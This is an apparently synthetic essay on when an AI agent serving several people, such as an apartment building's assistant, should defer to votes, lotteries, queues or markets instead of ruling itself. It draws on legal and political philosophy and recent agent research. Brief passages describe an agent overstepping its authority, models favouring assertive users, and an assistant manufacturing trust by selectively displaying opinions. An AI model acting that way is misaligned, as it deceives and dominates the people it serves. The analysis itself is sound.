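# When an AI agent should defer to markets or votes rather than adjudicate

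## Deciding a conflict and sending it to a procedure

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that answers people and also acts for them, for example by sending messages, booking rooms or spending money. Many agents serve one person, but others serve a household, a team at work or the residents of a building. The people in these groups will sometimes want incompatible things, and someone then has to decide who gets a scarce thing, what the group does, or who owes what to whom.

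The agent can adjudicate a conflict, weighing the parties' reasons and evidence and choosing the outcome itself. Or it can defer, letting a procedure it does not control settle the conflict and accepting the result. The procedure is usually a mechanism, a fixed rule that turns people's bids, rankings, votes or places in line into an outcome. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which of these rules give good outcomes when people act in their own interest. Lawyers and political philosophers have worried more about legitimacy, the quality of a decision that gives even the losers reason to accept it.

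### One agent, many principals

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions carry weight, from third parties, whose interests count but who give no instructions. When Claude negotiates for a user, the user is a principal and the other negotiator is a third party. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other negotiator without representing her interests. Anthropic also ranks principals, roughly and with exceptions: Anthropic itself, then the operators who build products on the model, then the users of those products. This ranking helps when an operator and a user disagree, but not when two users of the same product do, because they rank equally.

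People on the same rung can conflict without anyone being greedy or mistaken. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating AI agents that belong to different people, gives the example of a family planning a five-day trip. One member would like to camp and another prefers a boutique hotel; one wants the theme park, another a cultural workshop. Each wish is sensible, but the family doesn't have the time or money for all of them.

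In that example each family member has her own AI proxy, which acts only on her behalf. Qian and colleagues argue that the case is hard because it has no fallback. An agent with one principal can always ask her to decide. Among several independent principals, nobody has the authority to decide alone, so a resolution has to come from mutual agreement, a policy they adopted beforehand or an arbiter they have all accepted. Replacing the separate proxies with one shared agent does not give anyone that authority. If anything, it makes its absence easier to overlook, because the shared agent is technically able to book the hotel anyway.

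The shared agent's task also has a formal statement. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give each user a utility function U, a number for how well an action *a* serves her in light of her private circumstances and her level of authority. The agent should then choose the action that makes the weighted sum

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

as large as possible, looking only at actions that an explicit policy permits. Each weight w fixes how much one user counts. Yang and colleagues treat the weights as given from outside, which is reasonable for their purpose, but most of the difficulty in a real dispute sits in exactly those inputs. Somebody has to choose the weights. Somebody also has to find out the utilities, and the only people who know them may have reason to misstate them.

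Models have trouble with conflicting requests even when the weight of each person's request is settled. Yang and colleagues gave 26 models batches of requests from simulated colleagues whose authority levels the models could see. Each model had to pick the requests it should follow and then carry them out. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue it and post progress on a personal blog. Nearly every model did worse when the requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% accuracy to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, which had the best average across all the tests, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

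These are failures to obey a ranking, and the gap is small for the best models. The experiment did not address how a model should weigh people whom no policy ranks. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model trained to satisfy a single user, and given no explicit rule for arbitrating, may favor whoever words their request most assertively.

### What makes a decision an adjudication

The standard account of adjudication comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) defined it by the affected party's role in the decision, which is to present proofs and reasoned arguments. He first circulated the essay at Harvard in 1957, and the *Harvard Law Review* published it after his death.

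Fuller defines adjudication by the parties' opportunity to argue, though it might seem more natural to define it as whatever an impartial judge does. His reason is that a judge at a livestock fair and a baseball umpire must also be impartial and hand down decisions, yet neither has a duty to hear argument from the farmer or the batter. The need for an impartial judge follows from the opportunity to argue, since arguing before someone who has already made up his mind is pointless.

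Fuller argued that only adjudication guarantees participants a hearing for their arguments, even though candidates also give reasoned speeches and traders also try to persuade each other. A person takes part in making a contract by bargaining, and the other side is generally free to stop listening. In an election she takes part by voting. She may also campaign, and a good campaigner may move far more than one vote, but the institution guarantees her only her own vote. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument fails in a duty that a voter watching a televised speech doesn't have.

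Adjudication also happens outside the courts. In *Adjudication*, an encyclopedia article, Fellman and Jenks include parents ruling on their children's quarrels, labour arbitrators, and government agencies, which in the United States adjudicate far more disputes than the courts do. They also describe a case that shows how much the guarantee requires. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that when a board raised an individual taxpayer's property assessment, the taxpayer must be able to support his objections by argument, "however brief", and that letting him file them in writing was not enough. By that standard, an AI agent that scans everyone's messages and announces a winner is not adjudicating, and its role is closer to that of the livestock judge.

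Fuller held that an adjudicator carries a "burden of rationality" that trades and votes do not, because a party to a case can take part only by arguing. His example is a subsistence farmer with too many potatoes and a handful of onions, who trades some of his potatoes for onions. The trade is sensible for him, but it would be foolish for a farmer with a storehouse of onions and one bushel of potatoes. Its merit depends entirely on what the two parties want. The farmer can defend the trade by saying that it was good for him and good for the other man, but he would not know what it meant to defend it on general grounds. People do ask a judge to defend her decision on general grounds, and if she decides without regard to the proofs and arguments she heard, the hearing was a farce.

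Voting escapes the burden for a different reason. Fuller was willing to suppose that voters' preferences are ultimately emotional and cannot be rationally defended. Even then, the majority's will could control, simply because social order is steadier when it has broad support. He called this an impoverished conception of democracy, and it is, since many people think voters owe one another reasons too. The contrast with adjudication does not depend on this view of voters, though. An outvoted minority can demand a correct count, but unlike a party who loses before an adjudicator, it cannot demand that the result be justified by argument.

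The same essay distinguishes claiming a right from making a demand. Someone who says "Give me that!" may be begging or threatening, but someone who says she has a right to it commits herself to a principle that others can use to test what she says. A claim is therefore a reason why something is owed to a particular person, which is different from the good it would do her. A passenger who has booked the last seat on a bus has a claim to it, even if a passenger without a booking would enjoy the journey more.

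### Five procedures

In an auction, people bid for an item and the highest bidder gets it. Depending on the rules, the winner may pay her own bid or the highest losing bid. Bids are usually in money, but they can be in an artificial currency, which consists of tokens with no outside value that an organiser hands out by rule.

A queue serves people in the order they joined it. Nobody pays money, but people may spend a lot of time waiting, and whoever hears about the queue first has an advantage.

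A lottery draws winners at random from its entrants. Entrants normally have equal chances, but an organiser can weight them, for instance in favour of people who lost the last draw.

In a matching system, people rank the options they would accept and an algorithm assigns them. Many cities place pupils in schools this way. In a common version, each pupil applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity. Rejected pupils then apply to the next school on their lists. The process repeats until every pupil has a place or has run out of choices.

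In a vote, each member of a group marks a ballot, and a counting rule turns the ballots into one decision for everybody. A simple majority is enough when there are two options, but with three or more, the choice of counting rule can change the winner, because the option with the most first-place votes may still lose head-to-head against another.

### Private information, strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency

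Private information is what a person knows and the agent does not, especially how much she wants something. Suppose two neighbours each write to an agent that they badly need the only available storage locker. The first would pay up to $60 a month for it and the second up to $10, but their messages may be identical.

A mechanism is strategy-proof when nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others do. For example, the same locker could be sold by sealed bids, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. If the neighbour who values it at $60 bids $60 and the best rival bid is $45, she wins and pays $45. She would have paid the same if she had bid $50, but at $40 she would have lost a locker she could have had for less than it was worth to her. Bidding above $60 changes the result only if a rival has also bid above $60, and then she wins but pays more than the locker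 is worth to her. Bidding her true value is therefore her best choice whatever the others bid. If the winner paid her own bid instead, bidding $60 would leave her no better off than losing, so she would have to guess how far below $60 she could bid and still win.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Fuller's two farmers, one with too many potatoes and the other with too many onions, start at an outcome that is not Pareto efficient, because a swap would please both. They reach a Pareto efficient outcome once no further swap would suit them both. The standard is low: if one farmer owned all the potatoes and onions, and liked having them, that outcome would also meet it, because any gift to his neighbour would make him worse off.

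### Twelve tenants

An AI assistant serves the twelve tenants of an apartment building. It takes repair requests, books the laundry room and sends notices, and each tenant can write to it privately. In one month, tenants bring it three conflicts.

- **Parking.** The building has three parking spaces and seven tenants want one. One of the seven works nights, one has trouble walking, and the other five have given no particular reason.
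- **The courtyard.** Some tenants want to turn the courtyard into more parking. Others want to leave it as it is.
- **The ceiling.** A tenant says that a leak from her neighbour's bathroom ruined her ceiling, and she wants him to pay for the repair. He does not accept that the water came from his flat.

For each of them, the assistant has to work through the same questions in this order. It first asks whether it has the authority to decide, because even a wise ruling won't settle the conflict if the assistant has no standing to make it. Next it asks what kind of conflict it faces, and in particular whether the problem is polycentric, meaning that each part of the answer changes what the other parts should be. Then it asks whether it could learn enough to decide well. With those answers it can choose whether to decide or defer and, if it defers, choose or recommend a procedure. It must then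 work out how to behave inside that procedure, where it may be bidding or voting for several tenants at once. Finally, it checks for exceptions, where it should decide even though the earlier answers pointed to a procedure.

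## Does the agent have the authority to decide?

Before the building's assistant weighs anyone's reasons, it should check whether someone has already decided how to settle the dispute. A lease may assign a numbered parking space to a particular flat. The house rules may create a waiting list for parking, or require a vote before anyone alters a shared courtyard. The law may also apply. In the United States, for instance, fair housing law can require a landlord to reserve a space for a disabled tenant. The two neighbours in the ceiling dispute can turn to their insurers or to a small-claims court.

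When a rule like this exists, the agent should point to it and help people use it. If the agent thinks the rule is poor, it can tell whoever has the power to change it. But a tenant who has spent two years on the waiting list has made plans around it, and an agent that reopens the question because it has thought of a fairer allocation disrupts those plans.

Often there is no rule, or people disagree about what the rule means. The agent then has to ask whether its principals gave it the authority to decide.

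### Power to act and power to rule

In one sense the assistant can already allocate parking, because it has access to the system that registers cars to spaces. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a proposal for describing what AI agents may do, describes a participant's authority in terms of the operations it may perform, the binding decisions it may make, the resources these cover, and any approvals they need. The same software can have very different authority under different settings. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, can be set to ask for approval, to have approval granted automatically, or to run with full access.

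None of those settings makes Codex a judge between two programmers who disagree. Likewise, a caretaker may carry keys to every flat without having any say over who lives in them. Both lack what lawyers call a power-conferring norm. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), authority in law always depends on such a norm, which is a rule of a particular legal system that enables someone to change what others must do. An apartment building isn't a legal system, but its tenants can similarly ask which clause or resolution lets the assistant make decisions that bind them.

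An agent has the authority to decide only if the people entitled to grant it have done so. A tenant who tells the agent to "sort out the parking" has given it authority over her own request, but she cannot give it authority over her neighbours' requests. The landlord owns the spaces, so he may be able to let the agent assign them, but he cannot authorise it to decide whether one tenant owes another for a damaged ceiling. Those two tenants could authorise it themselves by agreeing to accept its ruling, which would be a form of arbitration.

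Software for agents handles the first kind of power much better than the second. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose actions affect other people, describes working systems that tie each user's identity to a record of permissions, limit the agent to the access it needs, and require extra approval for consequential steps. For conflicts among several principals, the review found only formal proposals. Other researchers have suggested limiting what an assistant may commit people to and letting those people veto its proposals.

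Qian and colleagues' protocol specifies who has the authority to resolve a conflict. At first, only the session's owner or a designated arbiter may do so. Once someone escalates the conflict, only the person it was escalated to or an arbiter may resolve it. Every resolution identifies the principal who made it. If no resolution arrives in time, the protocol freezes the disputed matter and blocks new changes.

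Freezing a dispute is a sensible default for an agent without authority, but it isn't neutral. During a freeze, tenants who like the courtyard as it is get what they want, and a disputed parking space that was empty stays empty. The agent should therefore take the dispute to someone who can decide it, or propose a procedure, and say how long the dispute has been waiting.

### The developers' written rules

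AI companies also limit what their models may decide. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions in a chain of command: OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the product's developer, then the user, then default guidelines. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies.

That rule works well when one person changes her mind, but badly for a shared assistant. When Yang and colleagues tested models with several users, they had to put everyone's messages, labelled by sender, into a single user role because the interfaces had no separate roles for different people. In that setup, a literal reading of the rule would favour whichever tenant wrote last, and two tenants who disagreed could keep overriding each other. OpenAI seems to have had one user in mind. But it also tells the model to look to the purpose behind its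 instructions, and a developer can rank the users explicitly, so a model need not behave this way.

OpenAI's rules on autonomy are more useful here. The assistant and the user should share an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. It must keep to that scope even if going beyond it seems to help the user. In OpenAI's example, the assistant may advise a user who is in a difficult situation with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative to resolve the issue. By that standard, the building's assistant can help the tenant whose ceiling was ruined draft a letter, but it cannot send her neighbour a verdict.

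OpenAI also bars its models from enforcing law or morality on their own initiative, and it pledges not to let anyone use them to erode civic participation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. Their summaries cover teenage users, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, and include no change to the ranking of instructions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released on 21 January 2026 according to Lawfare, lets an operator tell Claude how to prioritise different users. For example, one user may have authority over a project's design while another controls its resources, much as in a large organisation. Without such instructions, Claude has to rely largely on its own judgement.

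Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gain and use it through methods widely recognised as fair, such as elections, or through fraud and coercion; whether courts or a free press can still check them; and whether they act openly. Anthropic wrote these questions with coups and rigged elections in mind, but they also apply fairly well to a small building. An agent that quietly bypassed the tenants' vote would do badly on all three.

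### Four arguments for deferring

Suppose that no rule covers the courtyard and nobody has authorised the assistant to decide. Political philosophers have given several reasons why it shouldn't decide anyway, even if it is confident that it knows best. They were writing about states, which can imprison people, but the problem of making decisions that bind people who disagree also arises on a smaller scale.

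In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that majority voting is a respectful way to decide when a group needs a single decision and its members disagree in good faith about what it should be, including about what would be just. They can't settle the dispute by appealing to the just answer, since that is what they disagree about. Voting treats each person's view as equal to the others, without asking anyone to pretend to agree. Waldron also observed that judges on a court vote when they disagree. Giving a question to a court therefore reduces the number of people who vote on it, and giving it to one AI agent would mean that nobody votes.

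People can also disagree about procedures, and a tenant might reject majority rule as sincerely as her neighbour rejects the new parking spaces. Waldron's argument is more persuasive when the group already has a habit of voting. It also supports only votes, because a ballot on the courtyard records what each tenant thinks the building should do, while a bid records how much she wants something for herself. The argument could justify an auction only if the tenants voted to hold one.

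Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally in arranging the world they share. People know their own interests better than other people's, and even well-meaning people tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair. Nobody can therefore simply trust a decider's assurance that it counted everyone equally. As Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise as equal treatment. An equal vote meets this requirement, but an agent's ruling does not, even if the agent privately gave everyone equal weight.

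Christiano was defending an equal say in collective decisions, but his requirement that equality be visible also applies to other ways of allocating goods. A lottery for the parking spaces meets it, because everyone can see that each entrant has the same chance. An auction in which each tenant visibly starts with the same number of tokens meets it too. A queue applies one rule to everyone, though a tenant who works nights may be asleep when it opens. An auction in money is the hardest to reconcile with the requirement, because what people can bid depends on how much money they have, and some people object to selling certain goods at all.

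David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that any justification for one person's authority over another must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, where "qualified" excludes crazy or vicious views. Even if the assistant is wiser than the tenants, a tenant can reasonably doubt that it is, or doubt that this sort of wisdom entitles anyone to rule her, so its wisdom doesn't justify its authority. Estlund called the inference from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

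Estlund did not think fairness was enough either. If it were, flipping a coin would be as good a way to make laws as holding an election. He argued that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to do better than chance, in a way that is acceptable to all qualified points of view. The assistant can apply the same test to any procedure, including markets and queues. A draw for parking would probably pass if none of the tenants had a special need, but would probably fail if it gave a tenant who has trouble walking the same chance as everyone else, since most people can see that there is a better answer.

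The argument from accountability concerns what the powerful owe the people under them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. An assistant that decides who parks where is governing in this sense, on a small scale. Lazar argues that good aims are not enough to justify such power. The right body must also hold it and use it in the right way, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that this is so. They can tell only if someone explains the decisions to them. The explanation is therefore owed to the whole community, not just to the person who lost.

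The accountability requirement applies equally to votes, markets, queues and judges. An auction fails it if the organiser hides the bids. An agent that adjudicates might meet it if the agent gave its reasons, answered objections and faced a body that could overrule it. Accountability therefore restricts how an agent may decide, but the case for leaving the decision to a procedure must rest mostly on the other arguments.

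### The case for the better decider

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority can be justified by how it serves the people subject to it. On his account, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to those people. It is legitimate over a person if she would comply with those reasons better by following its directives than by acting on her own judgement. She should then follow the directive instead of weighing the reasons herself, because she would lose this benefit if she treated it as just one more consideration. Raz later added an independence condition, which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry.

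In Raz's theory, as *The Death of the Legal Author* points out, an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify them without weighing the reasons again. An assistant that tells the seven parking applicants it leans towards the night worker, depending on how one views shift work, has not given them a directive.

A capable assistant could easily meet Raz's test on some matters. If two tenants both believe a space is theirs, almost any clear allocation will serve them better than each acting on their own opinion every morning. But a lottery or a waiting list would help them for the same reason. Raz's test compares following an authority with acting alone, so it can justify obeying a procedure as readily as obeying an agent.

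Raz's test also applies to each person separately. He accepted that a government might have authority over most people on the safety of medicines but not over an expert pharmacologist. Suppose the neighbour accused of the leak is a plumber, who understands the pipes better than the assistant does. Unless he has strong enough reasons to want the quarrel settled either way, the assistant's finding might have authority over the tenant below but not over him, which is awkward for a ruling between the two.

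Richard Arneson went further in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that a vote is a share of power over other people and that nobody has a basic right to such power. It must be justified by what it does for the people subject to it. On his view, a group should therefore choose whichever arrangement produces the best results, counting respect for people's rights among those results. If a particular decider would reliably do better than a vote, that decider should decide, and Arneson saw no insult in this where the difference in competence is real. He thought democracy was likely to produce the best results in modern states, but that it was justified only if it did.

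This is a serious argument, because groups do sometimes vote for foolish things. It also explains why people accept the authority of a ship's captain in a storm.

Proceduralists think that how a group decides matters in itself, while others care only about the outcome. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) makes this disagreement precise by representing a decision as a triple (x, f, y), where x is what goes into the decision, such as the tenants' preferences, f is the rule, and y = f(x) is the outcome. Suppose seven tenants want to keep the courtyard and five want parking. A majority vote keeps it, and so would an agent whose rule is always to preserve green space. The two decisions have the same x and y but a different f. If two of the seven switched to parking, the vote would choose parking and the agent would still keep the courtyard. A person who cares only about outcomes has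 no preference between the two original decisions, but a proceduralist may accept the vote and reject the agent's decision.

The formalism leaves out some of what proceduralists care about. If an agent worked out what a majority vote would produce for every possible set of preferences and then announced the result, it would be using the same f as a real vote. Christiano could still object that nobody had actually had a say, and that the tenants had only the agent's word for the count. The same worry will arise about AI proxies that vote in elections.

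### Would a very competent agent qualify?

Rost tests the most extreme case, a superintelligent AI with a limited governing role, against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix the failures on scope and resilience, but the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its power. Rost traces the failures to a rarely stated assumption in theories of government that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

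The standard is demanding. A proposal must meet all six requirements, and Rost concedes that existing unelected bodies, such as central banks and courts, do not meet them all perfectly. An apartment building is also a much easier case, because its tenants can follow an argument about parking and a bad allocation can be undone next month.

Domination can still arise there. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, in which a person is dominated if someone has an unchecked capacity to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if the holder of that capacity is kind and never uses it. The tenants are dominated in this sense if the landlord installs the assistant and they cannot overrule it, however well it treats them. Rost finds that theories of fiduciary duty accommodate AI more easily, since they require only that the agent act in people's interest and that those people can revoke the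 arrangement. The tenants could arrange that with a right of appeal to a meeting and the power to end the assistant's role.

Explanation is a harder problem. Lazar gives three reasons why people cannot understand AI systems: companies keep the details secret, the systems have too many interacting parts, and the patterns a model learns are often unintelligible even to experts. An assistant can write a clear paragraph about why the night worker should have the space, but the tenants cannot easily check that the paragraph describes how it reached its decision. They can check a lottery by watching the draw in the lobby. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar finds it very hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic requirement of publicity.

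An authority also has to demonstrate its competence to the people it is meant to bind. Rost reads Raz as requiring that they be able to judge its track record. A plumber may eventually open the wall and show whether the assistant was right about the leak, but there will be no comparable check on the courtyard decision. Five years later, the tenants who wanted parking may still think the building made a mistake, and people will judge the assistant's record on such questions differently. The case for letting the better decider decide is therefore weakest where people disagree about what is valuable, which is also where Waldron's case for voting is strongest.

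The proceduralists would object even if the agent always decided correctly. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that making powerful AI systems beneficial or value-aligned is not enough to justify letting them exercise power in high-stakes settings, because they may still lack proper authority. Arneson could reply that this harms people for the sake of a principle. If a majority voted to take the only accessible parking space from a tenant who has trouble walking, a correct decision would surely matter more to her than a well-run vote.

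The reply works against the view that votes should always be obeyed, but few proceduralists hold that view. Christiano argued that a democratic decision loses its authority when it publicly denies someone's equal status. The reply also shows only that some results are too unjust to accept, not that the assistant should be the one to correct them. In an ordinary dispute that nobody has authorised it to settle, the assistant has good reason to defer, because it cannot prove to the people who would lose that its judgment is superior, while a lease, a meeting or a draw usually gives them something they can check.

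### Do losers accept the result?

On Arneson's view, acceptance matters too, because a ruling that people ignore does little good. The best-known research on acceptance is the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. When people had dealt with the police or the courts, their view of those institutions depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. They valued the chance to state their case, even when they thought it had made little difference to the result. These surveys cannot fully separate the effect of fair treatment from the attitudes people already had, but many later studies have found similar results.

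*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 300 participants considered an AI more ethical when it checked whether others had complied with moral rules than when it made the moral decisions itself. The result held after the researchers controlled for general attitudes towards AI. When the AI checked compliance, 35% of participants mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives. When it made the decisions, 18% did, and more participants wanted a human touch. This suggests that tenants may welcome an assistant that runs the parking draw but object to one that picks the winners.

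In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. They recruited a politically balanced group of 181 American crowd-workers and asked them to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. They randomly assigned who took a 45-minute voice interview with an AI beforehand and, separately, who saw a visualization of other participants' views. The visualization placed each person on a map by predicted support for the proposal, and users could listen to people across the range describe their experiences. Everyone then learned that the majority had gone against them.

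The table gives the effect of the visualization on people who had not taken the interview, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
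| Change in support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The first two effects are large. People trusted the decision more without coming to like it, which is what losers' consent requires. The effect on their willingness to abide by the decision is smaller and less certain, and it was measured only for simulated decisions that nobody had to live under.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also weakened the visualization's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18 among people who had both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and took losing harder. An agent should consider this before inviting every tenant to make her case ahead of a vote.

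In follow-up interviews, some participants who had been outvoted wanted an argument for the result, not just a correct count. One dismissed the explanation that a majority had supported the proposal, saying, "That's not a reason." Fuller, however, held that an outvoted minority cannot demand such an argument. Participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but were wary of it making the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

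The experiment did not compare a vote with a ruling by an AI, so it cannot show whether losers would accept one more readily than the other. It does show that a process can feel legitimate without being so. To make everyone lose, the researchers fixed the results in advance and chose the profiles in the visualization to match, which was reasonable for an experiment. The participants who saw those profiles trusted the outcome more. A building's assistant could produce the same trust by selectively displaying the neighbours' opinions, so the tenants need a way to check the count themselves.

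## What kind of conflict is it?

An assistant with no authority to decide a dispute can still suggest how to settle it, and the best suggestion depends on what the dispute is about. Neighbours can vote on the colour of a hallway, but they need evidence to find out whose pipe leaked. An agent can sort most of the conflicts it meets by asking whether someone claims a right that a standard can test, whether there is a fact to find, whether one outcome will bind everybody, and whether several people simply want the same thing. If more than one of these is true of a dispute, the agent may have to split it into parts.

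### Rights, facts and wants

A tenant who says her lease gives her the storage locker is appealing to a standard, the lease, while one who merely wants the locker is not. In *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator*, a 1962 paper on labour disputes, Fuller argued that without a standard nobody can tell which evidence is relevant or which argument is strong, so a roll of the dice would be about as rational as a ruling. Every set of rules produces some cases that could go either way, but he thought it enough that both sides knew where to look for the answer.

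Someone who has to decide without a standard will tend to supply one. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get dialysis. It relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which gave great weight to economic status (Das, 2022, *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*). An AI agent that has to pick the most deserving tenant is in a similar position.

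If the dispute is about a fact, someone has to look at the evidence. Fuller observed that voters can choose a president or authorise a bond issue, but they can't discover the cheapest way to build a bridge by holding an election.

Some outcomes bind a whole group. Tenants who disagree about whether the courtyard should be a garden or a car park still need a single decision, so Waldron's argument for majority voting applies. Three parking spaces, by contrast, can go to three different people.

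Often several people want the same thing, none of them has a claim to it, and no hidden fact would settle the matter. In that case, it would help to know how much each of them wants it.

### The paintings and the price of aluminium

Some conflicts are hard to judge even when the right and the standard are both clear. In 1959 a woman named Timken died in New York and left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery of Art "in equal shares". Her will did not say which museum should get which paintings. Even twenty paintings can be divided between two museums in more than a million ways.

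The problem is hard mainly because each assignment changes the case for all the others, not because there are many options. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. If each painting had a fixed value to each museum, a judge could hear evidence about the paintings one at a time and then add up the values. Fuller called such problems polycentric, a term he took from Michael Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty*.

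Fuller contrasted them with two kinds of case that courts handle well. In one, the answer is yes or no, as when a court decides whether an employee is entitled to a week's holiday. In the other, the answer is an amount. A plaintiff who asks for $10,000 may get anything from zero to the full sum, and each side knows whether to argue for more or less. Fuller compared the possible divisions of the paintings to positions on a checkerboard, where the best might be only a few moves from the worst. For the museums to argue their cases properly, the judge would have to propose an almost endless series of divisions and ask them to address each one.

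Fuller's other main example was a socialist state whose courts set all wages and prices. Courts would be too slow for this, but he thought the slowness was not the most fundamental problem. A rise in the price of aluminium affects the demand for thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic, and each of those changes has effects of its own. The size of the rise also determines who is affected. Suppose canning firms would switch from aluminium to steel if the price rose by five cents a pound, but not if it rose by three. Steelworkers then have a stake only in the five-cent rise. The court cannot know whom to hear until it has some idea of what it will decide, but if it settles the figure first, the steelworkers' arguments come too late to influence it.

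He compared the situation to a spider web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension, especially if a strand snaps.

A polycentric problem need not involve many people, since the paintings involved only two museums. It may also have a right answer. An engineer can have excellent reasons for the design of a whole bridge, but her only reason to set one girder at eighteen degrees is how it fits with the rest of the structure. A capable AI system might find a very good division of the paintings if it knew what each museum wanted. But the museums still could not argue about a million possible divisions at a hearing, so the system would be doing something closer to engineering or management than to judging.

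### Managerial direction and contract

Fuller could see "only two suitable methods" for solving such problems, "managerial direction and contract (reciprocity)". A coach who assigns football players to positions uses managerial direction. The museums used contract when they divided the paintings by agreement, through a procedure meant to serve both collections and be fair in money terms. Contract in this sense is broader than a market, since two parties can strike a bargain without prices.

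Voting does not appear in that sentence. According to Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, Fuller also considered legislatures suitable, because their members negotiate, adjust and make deals. So the bargaining solves the problem more than the final vote does. Fuller thought majority voting was poor at finding the best way to rearrange relations within the group that votes. If 51% slightly prefer one arrangement and 49% very strongly prefer another, a simple vote gives the 51% what they want, even though a deal might leave everyone better off.

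If management is a suitable method, an AI agent with a manager's job may allocate things without acting as a judge. Suppose the landlord asks the building's assistant to draw up the laundry timetable. It can choose hours that fit together, and change them when a machine breaks, without hearing arguments about every slot. It still needs to get the job from someone entitled to give it. If a tenant says that her lease promises her Tuesday evenings, the assistant has to deal with that claim before it fills in the timetable.

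Management also works best when people share an aim. The players on a football team all want to win, and the team can replace a coach who keeps losing. But each museum wanted to improve its own collection, so a manager would first have had to decide how much each museum's benefit should count. The museums had no obvious reason to leave that decision to a manager when they could bargain with each other.

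Fuller also warned against letting one person settle everything. Some unions and employers used a permanent umpire, who might hear their disputes for many years. If the umpire was willing to resolve any problem, including those unsuited to a judge, the parties came to depend on him and he became "a kind of super-manager". This saved them trouble in the short run, but over time he lost the moral force of a judge, which they might need in a crisis, and they could lose the ability to govern themselves. Fuller admitted that this picture might be too gloomy, and he offered no measurements. Still, an AI assistant seems even more likely to create such dependence, because it is available at any hour and can take any number of disputes.

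### How much is too much?

The legal scholar John Allison, in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), objected that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller and his followers recognised, at least in public administration. Fuller used the concept to mark where adjudication should stop, so if ordinary disputes are full of polycentric elements, the boundary is in the wrong place or too blurred to use.

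Fuller had conceded part of this. If a court holds that a railway was negligent because it built no underpass at one crossing, and the other crossings are no different, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line. Accidents during construction could then kill more people than the underpasses would save. The dispute between two parties is therefore partly a question about the whole railway. Fuller concluded that almost every case has some polycentric elements, and that the question is when they become so significant that adjudication has reached its limits.

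He gave no way to measure this, but his aluminium example suggests a rough test. The agent can list the people each plausible outcome would affect. If the list stays much the same, those people can argue about the outcome, but if it changes with every option, a hearing will achieve little.

Between those extremes, a decider can adapt its procedure. Fuller considered the case of an arbitrator who has to divide a fund for pay rises among many jobs. The arbitrator could issue a tentative award, which would become final unless one side showed why it should not. Fuller noted that a complicated case might take many rounds, and that people who like the draft will resist changes to it. An AI agent could run the extra rounds with little effort, but people who liked its drafts would resist changes too. Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, likewise reads Fuller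 as leaving room for courts to take on polycentric issues cautiously, by relying on negotiation among the parties.

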